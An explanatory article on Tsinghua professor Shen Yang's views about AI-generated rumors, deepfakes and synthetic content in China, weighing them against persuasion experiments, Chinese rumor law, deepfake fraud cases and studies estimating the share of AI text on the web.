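# Shen Yang on AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and synthetic content online

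## Who Shen Yang is and how he came to comment on AI rumors

Shen Yang (沈阳) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies, makes and comments on generative AI, software that learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or video. Chinese media ask him about the false stories, faked videos and machine-made articles that people produce with it. He made his fullest statement on the subject in April 2025, when state television interviewed him about a court case that someone had invented with AI.

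Tsinghua University lists Shen as a professor in both its School of Journalism and its School of Artificial Intelligence. At the School of Journalism, he directs the New Media Research Center and the Metaverse Culture Laboratory. His listed research areas are AI-generated content, new media, big data, online public opinion and the metaverse, a loose name for shared virtual worlds. His work on public opinion is the most relevant to rumors, since it concerns what people post and how it spreads. He is also the principal expert of a major state-funded project on internet governance, and he designed a data platform that processes more than 100 million entries a day. The university's profile of him doesn't include findings from this work.

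He also sits on nearly ten expert committees of Chinese ministries and commissions. The profile leaves out which ministries and what he advises them on. The seats show that officials value his advice, but not that he speaks for them or contributed to the Labeling Measures, China's 2025 rules on marking AI-made content.

Shen may have spent years detecting copied text before he began generating text by machine. SHINE's *Call to get tough on copied papers* quotes a Shen Yang who was then an associate professor of information management at Wuhan University. He had built ROST, a program that compared academic papers with 18.8 billion web pages and 4.9 million other papers and underlined the matches. Caixin Global's *Chinese Thesis Ghostwriting Scandal Reveals Huge Gray Market* (2018) cites the Wuhan academic's estimate that China's underground trade in papers was worth as much as 1 billion yuan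 in 2009. The two are probably the same man, since the Tsinghua profile also mentions information management, but neither article links them.

### An AI story in a human competition

According to the Tsinghua profile, Shen's team has used AI to make over 10,000 paintings, over 1,000 pieces of music, and a short film, *Chinese Mythology*, produced with the state broadcaster CCTV. His best-documented AI work is a science fiction story, "Land of Machine Memories", about a neural engineer who loses all memory of her family and goes looking for it with an AI friend. In 2023 the story won second prize in a competition for young science fiction writers in Jiangsu province.

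China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024) gives the fullest account of how Shen made the prizewinning work. He typed requests to an AI program over 66 rounds of dialogue, working on and off for three hours. The program could handle only a limited length of text at a time, so he first had it write an outline, then enriched the outline, settled the content paragraph by paragraph and put the pieces together. The draft came to 43,061 characters and the prizewinning version to 5,915. The program also supplied the title, the illustrations and the pen name, QuartZen.

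Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) describes the text as written entirely by AI, with some editing by Shen. That seems fair for the sentences, but it understates the work of prompting, choosing and cutting. Shen said he would publish his method, and readers soon found the prompts and drafts online. In the comments on *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader reported that many prompts just told the AI to write the next paragraph strictly according to the outline, while in others it was told to write something wildly creative and shocking. Another reader thought the prose was poor but saw nothing that made him doubt a human had written it. Both thought the posted drafts were shorter than the press had reported.

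Fu Changyi, who directs the science fiction committee of the association behind the competition, knew of Shen's work with AI and invited him to enter. The rules did not forbid AI. Fu kept the story's origin from the judges, which made it, he told China Daily, "a bit like an experiment". One of the six judges recognized that AI had written the story. Three voted for it, just enough for a second prize. The novelist Wang Yanzhong admitted that he had not realized at first that AI wrote it, and thought it outstanding compared with beginners' work. Another novelist on the panel, Suo Hefu, found it disjointed and weak as literature but still gave it 72 points, while he gave some human entries 27.

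It was a loose experiment. The competition is mainly for beginners, and 38 of nearly 200 entries won a second prize or better, so the story placed in about the top fifth of an amateur field. (China Daily reports 90 winners, but its categories add up to 65.) Fu's role is also unclear. Language Log describes him as one of the judges, and if he was one of the six, he knew from the start and may have cast one of the three votes. Still, a short text that took an afternoon to produce got past most of a panel of experienced readers who had no reason to suspect it. People scrolling through a news feed are in much the same position and usually have less experience.

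### His commercial interest

Shen also has a stake in the technology. *清华教授沈阳把AI逼成了会自己进化的「新物种」* (2026), an interview feature that the AI outlet Xinzhiyuan published on the portal NetEase (网易), introduces him as chief scientist of the AI company ZeeLin and reports that he personally uses nearly 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. The feature promotes ZeeLin's framework for "self-evolving" AI, which is meant to improve its own skills with use. The Tsinghua profile does not mention ZeeLin, so the evidence for his position there comes from a feature that is close to an advertisement.

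Shen knows from practice how easily AI produces fluent text, which many commentators on AI rumors do not. At least on the surface, someone who sells AI tools also gains little from telling the public that AI output is untrustworthy. He could gain from seeming the responsible expert, but that is a weaker incentive. Bias is more likely in his remedies, because a person with his interests has reason to prefer measures that leave people free to generate whatever they like, such as labels and checks, over limits on the tools themselves. None of this makes his warnings or proposals wrong, but it is a reason to test the proposals harder than the warnings.

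网易 also credits him with the idea that people used to trust a result because they understood the reasoning behind it, but with AI they will have to give limited trust to results they can verify but cannot explain. This works for a computer program, which can be run, or a material, which can be tested. It is much harder to apply to a video of a disaster in a distant city, because the viewer has no quick way to check it.

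### AI rumors, deepfakes, synthetic content and hallucinations

People often use these four terms as if they meant the same thing, though they pick out different problems.

- An AI rumor is a false or unverified claim of fact that someone makes wholly or partly with generative AI and spreads as true. In one case from 新华网's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026), a police list of ten cases on the state news site Xinhuanet (新华网), a man posted an AI video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing while tourists fled.
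- A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not. On the same list, a seller used AI to borrow a public figure's likeness, without permission, for livestream shopping.
- Synthetic content is any text, image, sound or video that AI has made, whether true or false, harmful or harmless. Shen's 10,000 paintings are synthetic content.
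- A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model produces as if it were fact, without anyone having asked for a falsehood. A chatbot that answers a medical question by citing a journal article that does not exist has hallucinated.

The categories overlap. A hallucination becomes an AI rumor once somebody posts it as fact, perhaps in good faith. "Land of Machine Memories" is synthetic content but not a rumor, because readers of a story are not expected to believe that its events happened. The judges did not know who or what had written it, but authorship is a separate matter from whether a text is true.

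Some writers make intent part of the definition. Zhang Shiyao, a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua, does so in *AI谣言深度研究报告* (张, 2026), a report on AI rumors produced with AI assistance. Zhang includes unintentional misleading but puts more weight on deliberate, automated manipulation. The definition above doesn't require intent, because a reader misled by a false story is no better off if the person who posted it believed it.

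By the time state television interviewed Shen, Chinese officials were already treating AI rumors as a distinct problem. The country's joint rumor-debunking platform put AI-made falsehoods first among the main types of rumor in its review of February 2025, *利用AI造谣扰乱视听 联动整治维护网络清朗* (2025), on the news site Huanqiu (环球网). It linked them to the boom in AI applications that followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. After an earthquake at Kuqa in Xinjiang, accounts posted AI images of collapsed houses that did not match the event, and other users added AI fire effects to pictures of schools. The internet regulator also singled out fabricated written claims. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* lists among them a claim that 5.2 percent of the generation born after 1980 had already died. These examples show which rumors worried officials but don't establish how common they were.

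### What "rumor" means in Chinese usage and law

The Chinese word *yaoyan* (谣言) is translated as "rumor", but it is harsher than the English word. *谣言满天飞？* (2023), a set of teaching slides from the library of Renmin University of China, compares the two. In Western research, a rumor is an unverified account of something that interests the public, and it may turn out to be true. *Yaoyan* has a broad sense that matches this, but in its narrow sense the content is false, and the word appears alongside "malicious".

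The difference matters most when nobody yet knows the truth. The slides discuss whose confirmation should count, and whether an eyewitness or the official media is more credible. Their working answer is the current consensus of the relevant professional community. That suits a claim about whether long underwear weakens resistance to cold, but no such consensus exists in the first hours after an accident.

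Police use the word "rumor" broadly. In December 2025 a blogger wrote that a tea chain's high-caffeine drinks were skirting the edge of "quasi-drugs". 环球网's *真相来了丨一句不实言论让茶饮企业深陷舆论风暴 警方亮剑涉企网络谣言* presents this as an online rumor against a business, and in it a Shanghai police officer says the comparison could frighten people who know little about milk tea. The remark may well have been unfair, but it is partly a loaded comparison, which an English speaker would more likely call an exaggeration or a slur than a rumor.

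Two provisions set the penalties. One is Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers minor offenses that police punish without a criminal trial. It applies to anyone who intentionally spreads rumors, makes false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies, or otherwise sets out to disturb public order. The penalty is five to ten days of detention, plus an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan. In lighter cases, it is either up to five days of detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. This wording comes from a revision that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises Public Security Administration Punishments Law* (2025), so cases from 2025 fell under the older text.

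Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law is narrower and carries much heavier penalties. Its second paragraph uses the term "false information" instead of "rumors" and covers only information about dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. It applies to people who invent such information and spread it online or in other media, and to people who pass it on knowing that it is false, if they seriously disturb social order. They face up to three years in prison, short-term detention or supervision in the community. If the consequences are serious, they face three to seven years in prison.

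Neither provision mentions AI. A person who invents a flood with a video generator commits the same offense as one who invents it in text, though a convincing video may disturb public order more. The ten cases that 新华网 carried on November 24, 2026 give some idea of how police handle such fabrications. Police took criminal measures, which come before any trial and are not convictions, against three people: the man with the glass bridge, another who had faked deep flooding at a night market in Guangzhou, and a third who had depicted himself in police uniform. The other seven cases ended in administrative penalties. They included an invented exam scandal, a fictitious norovirus outbreak and a fake production line for poisonous artificial rice. Police said the motive in eight of the ten cases was to gain attention and followers. The other two involved a fan with a grievance and the livestream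 seller.

### What kind of record his views rest on

Shen has expressed his opinions on AI rumors mostly in broadcast interviews, reports by his research center, and talks. The interviews show what he was willing to say in public at the time, although an editor chose which sentences to keep. Unless he names a study that readers can check, they are poor evidence of how many AI rumors circulate or how many people believe them. Many people may have contributed to a center report, so a figure in one is not necessarily his own claim.

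It can be hard to tell which statements are Shen's. Much of the Xinzhiyuan feature has no quotation marks, so his ideas are difficult to separate from the outlet's promotion of them. Zhang's report has Tsinghua's name on its first page, but it is not Shen's work and identifies no link to his center.

CCTV has made a film with Shen, but an academic is unlikely to use state media to attack the way police apply rumor law. If he says little there about the misuse of that law, his silence is weak evidence that he approves.

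## The invented "AI misdiagnosis" trial and why AI rumors persuade

On March 13, 2025, someone posted an article on a Chinese online platform saying that the country's first "AI misdiagnosis" case had come to trial that day at the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. In the story, a Beijing woman went to a top-grade hospital in December 2024 with persistent chest pain, and the doctor consulted the hospital's own AI diagnosis system. The next day the woman had a heart attack and died.

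Much of the article described what the AI company, the hospital and the doctor each argued at the supposed hearing. It then discussed gaps in the law and the consequences for the industry. Readers posted more than a hundred replies.

There was no such trial. Reporters from the state television program *Rule of Law Online* (法治在线) asked the court, and the deputy head of its case-filing division told them that a search of the filing and trial systems had found nothing. Their report, *如何对待AI生成的文章?* (2025), which Huanqiu carried on April 9, names neither the platform nor the author and offers no evidence that AI wrote the article. Shen and the reporters both assume that it did, and they may well be right. Shen treats rich detail and specialist terms as marks of an AI rumor, but a law student could have produced the same piece, so those marks can't show who wrote it.

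### Filling in the details

Shen said AI can now easily produce an article with all the elements of a news story: time, place, people and event. Because the model reasons by probability, he said, it fills in whatever the user has left out and can design every detail.

That is a reasonable simplification for television. A language model builds text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what is already there. Court reports nearly always contain a date, a court, a plaintiff and a dispute, so a model asked for a court report tends to include all of these, whether or not the user supplied them. Unless the software also looks up sources, nothing in this process depends on whether the trial happened.

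The mechanism explains why such an article is easy to make, but not what its author intended. The author may have wanted a fake trial, or may have asked an innocent question about AI and medical liability and received a hallucination. Intent is sometimes unclear in Chinese cases. State television thought the false death rate for people born in the 1980s probably came from an "AI computation error", according to Sixth Tone, yet police detained the three people they had traced the rumor to.

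Some of the best recent evidence on whether detail makes people believe things comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants said how far they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The more fact-checkable claims a conversation contained, the more it changed people's minds. Across the groups in the experiment, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12 and lost its entire advantage over coached championship debaters.

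The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Counting only the accurate claims predicted the effect less well, at 75 percent. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This fits Shen's view that a mass of specifics passes for substance, but it isn't a direct test. The participants were discussing policy in a live chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, not skimming an article about a court case. The 89 percent also comes from only 13 group averages, which nearly always fit a trend more closely than individual results do.

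Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the amount of detail in AI replies. They had 304 Americans judge statements before and after reading a reply. Some replies had one key fact and one source, while others had at least two of each plus statistics. The detailed replies moved beliefs more, especially in a neutral tone. Replies in a very confident tone also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. News reports usually have a neutral tone, which may make an invented one more persuasive. But the AI's factual answers in this experiment were always correct, so the result can't show that detail helps a falsehood as much as a truth.

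Detail may mislead even readers who know the subject. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans and people from other countries judged real news about South Africa alongside fake news that the researchers had made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The South Africans relied more on specific details, statistics and their own knowledge, while the others paid more attention to the quality of the writing and its emotional tone. The South Africans were very good at recognizing the true stories but worse than the others at spotting the fakes. The invented details may have seemed plausible to them, or they may have been more willing to believe any story about their own country.

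### Expert wording without an expert

Shen said that a writer normally has to learn a field before using its specialist vocabulary. AI has absorbed almost all of humanity's public knowledge, so it can use fairly advanced terms in any field. This makes an article like the one about the trial look professional, and therefore especially deceptive.

"More or less all" is an exaggeration. People could also borrow expert wording before AI, by copying it or paying a ghostwriter, but that took time or money. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Qing Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that polished prose used to be a rough sign of competence because it took time or money to produce, and that it stops being one when anybody can produce it with almost none of either.

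They also ran an experiment closely related to Shen's claim. They prepared six short academic summaries on the history of silk, the chemistry of matcha tea and quantum computing, some true and some false. The false ones matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style, and included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B". Eighty-one people with no expertise in the subjects rated summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the summaries carried no label or other cue, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

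Among the summaries without a cue, the design fails to separate truth from topic, since the false ones were about silk and matcha and the only true one was about quantum computing. People may have felt less sure about quantum computing, and that alone could have lowered the true summary's score. The researchers also wrote the false summaries themselves, so the result applies to polished falsehoods in general.

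Readers did much better in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), giving a scientifically accurate health dialogue an average credibility score of 5.30, against 3.73 for a moderately pseudoscientific one and 3.36 for a strongly pseudoscientific one. One possible reason is that many people know enough about health to notice when something is wrong, while few can name the dynasties of ancient China. If so, expert wording is most persuasive on subjects where readers have nothing to check it against. For most people, a trial over who is liable for an algorithm's mistake is one of those subjects.

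The sham legal analysis may also have helped persuade readers. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which an AI system gave people deceptive explanations along with its answers. The explanations made them believe false information more than they did without AI. The Haidian article likewise gave readers reasons, laying out what each side had supposedly argued.

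Testing Shen's claim would require comparing a technical version of a falsehood with a plain version of the same falsehood, and none of these experiments does that. There is fairly good evidence that polish misleads people, but the idea that specialist terms in particular do so, while plausible, is still mostly an inference.

### From a false belief to a decision

Shen said an invented event does harm by leaving an impression. People come to accept some opinion or fact from the article, he said, and this will "certainly" affect their next decision. He distinguished rumors that change thoughts and actions at once from rumors that slowly alter people's understanding without their noticing.

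Some rumors do have immediate effects. Zhang Shiyao's 2026 report on AI rumors includes the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. In May 2023 the picture spread from a small account through financial accounts and news outlets, and it briefly unsettled the markets before local police and firefighters denied that there had been an explosion. The report's first page credits only Zhang and AI, but its last page names Shen as the other compiler. It doesn't show which parts he wrote.

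The only visible effect of the Haidian article is the hundred or so replies. The television report gives no example of a patient refusing an AI-assisted diagnosis after reading it, though it is easy to imagine someone with chest pain doing so. "Certainly" is too strong, because belief does not reliably lead to action. In the health experiment, people found the pseudoscience less credible than the accurate version but were about as willing to share it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts about artificial sweeteners repeatedly through AI. Readers found the results more credible and convincing than the originals, but their intended behavior did not change to match.

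The evidence for slow effects is weaker still. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants five to ten months after the conversations. AI had initially moved opinion in this group by 12.9 percentage points, and 1.9 points remained, a drop of about 85 percent.

Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the gradual influence Shen had in mind. They assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Participants may have had little exposure to the quiet arguments, since most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

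Both experiments measured opinions about policy, whereas Shen was talking about belief in an event that never happened. A false memory of "that case where the AI missed a heart attack" might last longer than a change in opinion about policy, especially if the reader never sees a correction. These experiments can't rule that out, but they give little reason to assume it. The 2026 report that Shen helped compile also emphasizes short-term harm. It concludes from several well-known fakes that AI rumors are dangerous because they cause real consequences quickly, rather than because they deceive people for long.

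### Rumors by the thousand

The trial article was long and fairly elaborate, but much of the trade in AI rumors is cruder. In April 2024 the Ministry of Public Security publicized the case of a company in Nanchang, Jiangxi province, that operated as a "multi-channel network", a kind of agency for social media accounts. Wei Sijia described its methods in a 2024 article for the magazine *China Emergency Management*, which Huanqiu republished. The company entered keywords into AI software, which gathered material from the web and turned it into articles of several hundred to more than a thousand characters. Most of the content was invented, and the company added fake pictures that seemed to fit. According to a 2026 article on CCIDnet, a technology news site, the keywords came from a service that predicts trending topics, and the headline came before the text.

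At its peak the company produced 4,000 to 7,000 articles a day, or one every 12 to 22 seconds around the clock, so it's hard to believe that anyone read them all before they were published. Wei puts its income at over 10,000 yuan a day, or roughly two yuan an article if the estimate applies to the busiest days. A business like that can make money even if no single article is convincing, as long as enough of them get a few clicks. Nobody seems to have counted how many people read the articles.

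A 2024 story more closely resembles the Haidian trial. It claimed that a 65-year-old fruit seller in Jinan faced a fine of more than 1.4 million yuan for trading without a license. Sixth Tone reports that a media company in Changsha made the story up with AI to attract clicks, and that local authorities found no record of such a case. Like the trial, it was an invented legal dispute with a sympathetic victim and a precise figure, but it needed no legal vocabulary because the size of the fine was enough to make people angry.

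The ten police cases from November 2026 on 新华网 give a rough idea of how often rumors take the form Shen described. Six rely on fabricated images or video, including the collapsing glass bridge, a "school uniform with plastic in it" and a forged screenshot of a performer's social media post, and a seventh is the livestream seller's deepfake. The other three are mainly written claims, about a haul of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan, a norovirus outbreak across four provinces, and an exam candidate who expected 715 points, received 299 and found someone else's handwriting on the paper. All three contain the kind of detail Shen pointed to but, judging by the police summaries, none depends much on expert language.

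Police selected these cases, but a larger study from outside China also found that AI-generated misinformation mostly included images or video. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. They classed 7.33 percent as AI-generated, and about 87 percent of those had an image or video, compared with 70 percent of the rest. This probably undercounts text, because users can point out a sixth finger in a picture but have little reason to mention AI when a paragraph reads fluently.

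### What Shen's account of text leaves out

A picture can persuade people without specialist vocabulary, and it may not begin as a rumor. After the Shigatse earthquake in January 2025, images of a small boy buried in rubble spread widely online. Police established that someone had made them with AI and posted them in November 2024. A person, not the model, later supplied the time and place by attaching the images to the earthquake. In a commentary on Huanqiu about the case, Lu Honglei and Lu Qingyou argue that pictures deceive because people treat seeing as the most direct kind of evidence.

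Shen also focused on why people believe rumors, which is a different question from why they share them. Drolsbach and colleagues had an AI model rate how believable each post was and checked a sample of its ratings against those of human coders. The model put 77 percent of the AI-generated posts in the least believable category, compared with 62 percent of the others. Yet the AI-generated posts received about 16 percent more reposts and 19 percent more likes, after adjusting for factors such as topic and account size. Many were entertainment, and people may have shared them because they were funny or striking. That would be less worrying than mass deception, although a joke can easily reach people who take it seriously.

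The 2026 report focuses more on how rumors spread. It describes how they move from small accounts and fringe groups, through recommendation algorithms and bots, to other platforms where screenshots lose their original context. It also describes a "complexity paradox", in which rumors that combine more kinds of media spread less. That seems to conflict with the data from X, where posts with images got 30 percent more reposts than posts without media, and posts with video got 46 percent more.

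The report gives no sample size for the paradox. It says an independent-samples t-test showed a correlation of -0.2169, but that test compares the averages of two groups and does not itself produce a correlation. The compilers say that people checked the key content of this AI-assisted report. Whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence about the t-test, it uses the right vocabulary and gives a figure to four decimal places, so a reader without statistics would have no reason to doubt it.

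## Deepfake fraud and the growing share of AI-made content online

Shen's April 2025 warning was about written stories. No dated public statement of his has surfaced on face-swapping or voice-cloning fraud, AI content outnumbering human work, hallucinations entering the web, or public trust, apart from his idea that people will have to trust results they can verify but not explain. His team published a report on AI-generated content, Tsinghua University's *AIGC发展研究* (2024), but it describes a core team of nearly 800 people, most of them on the business side, so it does not necessarily reflect his own views.

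These subjects still bear on his argument. If convincing falsehoods are now as easy to produce as he said, the effects should show up in fraud and in what people publish online.

### What a fake face does in a fraud

In 2025 Chinese prosecutors disclosed a case in which fraudsters used face-swapping and synthetic speech to create a fake army officer. According to China Youth Daily's *有图有真相？AI时代，眼见未必为实* (2026), there were 13 victims, and the gang moved more than 13 million yuan. If all of that came from the 13, they lost about a million yuan each on average. The newspaper's one-sentence account omits how the victims met the officer and what he asked them for.

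RADII's *AI Deepfakes Are On the Rise in China* recounts an earlier fraud whose steps are clearer. A fraudster video-called a man named Guo, using AI to imitate a friend's face and voice. The fraudster said he had to pay 4.3 million yuan as part of a bid for an out-of-town project. He asked to make the payment through Guo's company account and promised to send Guo the money first. Guo received a screenshot showing the deposit and transferred the 4.3 million. He contacted the police as soon as he realized he had been deceived, and the bank blocked about 3.3 million yuan. According to a June 2023 headline in Xinmin Weekly, a fraud of the same size took ten minutes.

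The fake face and voice convinced Guo that he was talking to his friend, but the fraudster also needed the screenshot to convince him that he had been paid. People could forge screenshots long before generative AI. Guo could have stopped the fraud by hanging up and calling his friend on a number he already had, or by checking his company's balance before he paid. Checking the balance is the better precaution because it works even against a perfect deepfake.

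Calling back would have helped the officer's victims less, since they probably had no real acquaintance to call. They would have had to confirm his identity with the army or refuse to send money to a man they knew only online.

*以假乱真的AI诈骗，如何防范？* (2025), a page in a Chinese evening newspaper, suggests checking for a deepfake during a call by asking the caller to blink three times, touch their nose or pass a hand in front of their face, and watching for delays and distortions. Xiao Zihao, co-founder of a Chinese AI company, told Xinmin Weekly that some fraudsters play a prepared face-swapped video. The test should expose these videos because they can't respond to requests, but a live face swap can, so detecting one depends on visible glitches.

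That advantage is shrinking. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2025) wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that fake faces, voices and full-body performances had improved far more during 2025 than many experts expected. He has since told an American broadcaster that some simple tricks still work on live calls, according to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Featured on Scripps News Discussing Real-Time Deepfakes*. The evening newspaper also recommends asking for something only the real person would know, but its examples include birthdays and phone numbers, which a well-prepared fraudster may already know.

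Other scams use a video instead of a call. *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”* (2026), an article from China's national rumor-debunking service, describes a 72-year-old who bought a product because a "medical expert" recommended it in a video. The buyer learned that the face was fake only when their children produced a statement from the real expert. Checking the expert's own account or employer's website first might have prevented the purchase. The same article puts the price of cloning a celebrity's voice at 1.98 yuan.

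Hangzhou police dealt with a gang that used forged face-verification videos to get past a platform's login check and steal personal information. Because the videos had to fool only an automated check, public caution could not have prevented the theft. China Youth Daily's commentary argues that banks and platforms should stop accepting a face or voice as sufficient proof of identity.

Blackmailers can use deepfakes against victims who know the images are false, because other people might believe them. In *专访全国政协委员、安天科技肖新光* (2026), the security executive Xiao Xinguang says two of his colleagues received blackmail messages with face-swapped images after they appeared on the same television program. He says the criminals routinely follow news programs, look up the people who appear and send them forged material.

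These cases show how the frauds work, but they can't show how common they are.

### Four measurements of AI text on the web

Researchers estimate how much web text is AI-written by running a sample of pages through detectors, programs that judge from wording patterns whether AI wrote a text. Recent estimates range from 10 percent to about 50 percent, largely because the studies count different things.

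The highest figure comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that AI produced most of the text in 35.9 percent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in 48 percent within two years. The share has stayed near half since early 2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that a 2022 Europol report expected AI to produce 90 percent of online content by 2026, far above that share.

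*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used web pages saved by the Internet Archive and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, found significant signs of AI in only 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. The newest and largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates the share at 24 percent for pages in all languages in August 2026.

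| Study | What it counts | Sample | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English articles and listicles of at least 100 words | 55,400 pages | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% since early 2025 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 10,000 pages from each of 49 web scans | Open Pangram | 10% in July 2026 |
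| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text | 5.1 million pages from 71 web scans | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 24% in August 2026 |

Graphite and Dolezal's team both looked at new pages. Graphite's figure is higher, even though its rule for calling a page AI-made sounds stricter, since most of the text has to be AI-written or AI-assisted. The most likely reason is that Graphite counted only articles and listicles, which people often produce in bulk to attract search traffic. Dolezal's team included all kinds of pages and tested only the longest paragraph of each.

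Pew's 10 percent is low partly because many of the pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. Pew notes that this is in line with Dolezal's result, but the match is weaker than it looks because Pew's figure covers more than three and a half years of publishing, while Dolezal's covers what was new in mid-2025. According to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, so the 35 percent comes from a non-random set of at most about 1,500 pages.

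The gap between the estimates from Pew and Visokay's team is harder to explain. Both sampled Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web roughly once a month, included old pages, and used Open Pangram. Yet Visokay's team estimates 32.8 percent for pages only in English, more than three times Pew's figure. They point out that Pew reported the share its detector flagged, without correcting for mistakes. But missed pages alone would explain the gap only if the detector missed about seven in ten AI pages, which seems too many. Visokay's team also left out very short pages and removed menus and other standard text before testing, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

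The AI share of the whole web can keep growing despite Graphite's plateau. If half of all new articles are AI-made, each month's output raises the AI share of an archive that people once wrote almost entirely themselves. Visokay's team found that the overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### What people read, and what is known about Chinese

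These studies give every page equal weight, regardless of how many people read it. Graphite's first report, from 2025, also looked at what search engines and chatbots show people. Humans had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's results and 82 percent of those that chatbots cited, according to a summary of Axios' *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*.

Visokay's team found something similar when they ranked websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6 percent on the best connected, which include Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*. Links and search rankings are only rough guides to readership, but both suggest that AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is on the web.

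No comparable figure seems to exist for Chinese. The nearest is Visokay's 17.0 percent for pages with no English, which combines all other languages. Even a Chinese figure from Common Crawl would miss a lot, because Common Crawl scans only public pages. The faked flood videos of 2026, for example, spread on WeChat, Douyin and Kuaishou.

China does have evidence that AI content is made in large volumes. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI造谣“产业化”呼唤治理手段“系统化”* (2026) reports that some operators can each make several thousand false items a day, which suggests that the Nanchang company was not an isolated case. A Hangzhou court ordered the maker of an AI writing tool, which sold lifetime membership for 168 yuan, to pay 100,000 yuan in damages because the tool generated product recommendations and travel tips for people to post as their own experience. None of this shows what fraction of Chinese posts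 AI has written, and Chinese commentators who say that AI content is flooding the internet can't yet quantify it.

### Harms that the 35 percent study did and did not find

A large share of AI text online would matter less if that text were as accurate and varied as human writing. Dolezal's team tested six common fears about AI text. They surveyed American adults on each fear, then checked whether a matching measure of web text changed with the AI share from month to month.

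The data supported two of the fears. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more of them were positive in tone (0.56). In a direct comparison, AI pages were also 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were, and their average positivity score was about twice as high.

The team found no significant rise in false statements. The correlation was -0.19, so if anything, months with more AI text had slightly fewer. Nor did they find that writing styles were converging, although 83 percent of the people surveyed thought so. They also found no significant sign that pages had fewer links to outside sources or more padding. Most respondents believed in all six harms. (For accuracy, the paper gives 75.1 percent agreeing, 14.3 percent neutral and 20.6 percent disagreeing, which adds up to 110, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.)

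The study has only 33 monthly samples, so a correlation must reach roughly 0.35 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a modest decline in accuracy. It also covers English pages up to May 2025, not Chinese social media. Still, it is evidence against the idea that more AI text automatically means more falsehood. It doesn't contradict Shen, who was talking about invented events, because a few fabricated reports of trials and floods can do a lot of damage even if the average page stays as accurate as before.

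Dolezal and colleagues suspect that the bigger danger is a loss of trust. People may start to doubt everything online, and liars can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The study didn't test this, but it found that among those who took a side, 88.3 percent of people who seldom use AI believed in the harms, compared with 76.2 percent of regular users. Familiarity with AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it.

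### When an AI system repeats a rumor

State television has described a chain from rumor to AI citation to more rumors, in 环球网's *9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识* (2025). Someone posts an invented story, and an AI system that searches the web includes it in an answer, perhaps with a link. A user who trusts the answer repeats the story elsewhere, and the next search turns up what look like two independent sources.

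In the program's example, three people in Shanghai used AI to invent a story that a former director of Huashan Hospital had died on a bench in another hospital's corridor because nobody treated his appendicitis in time. Different versions spread widely within 24 hours. The example shows mass production of a false story, but the report doesn't mention an AI system citing the story as fact.

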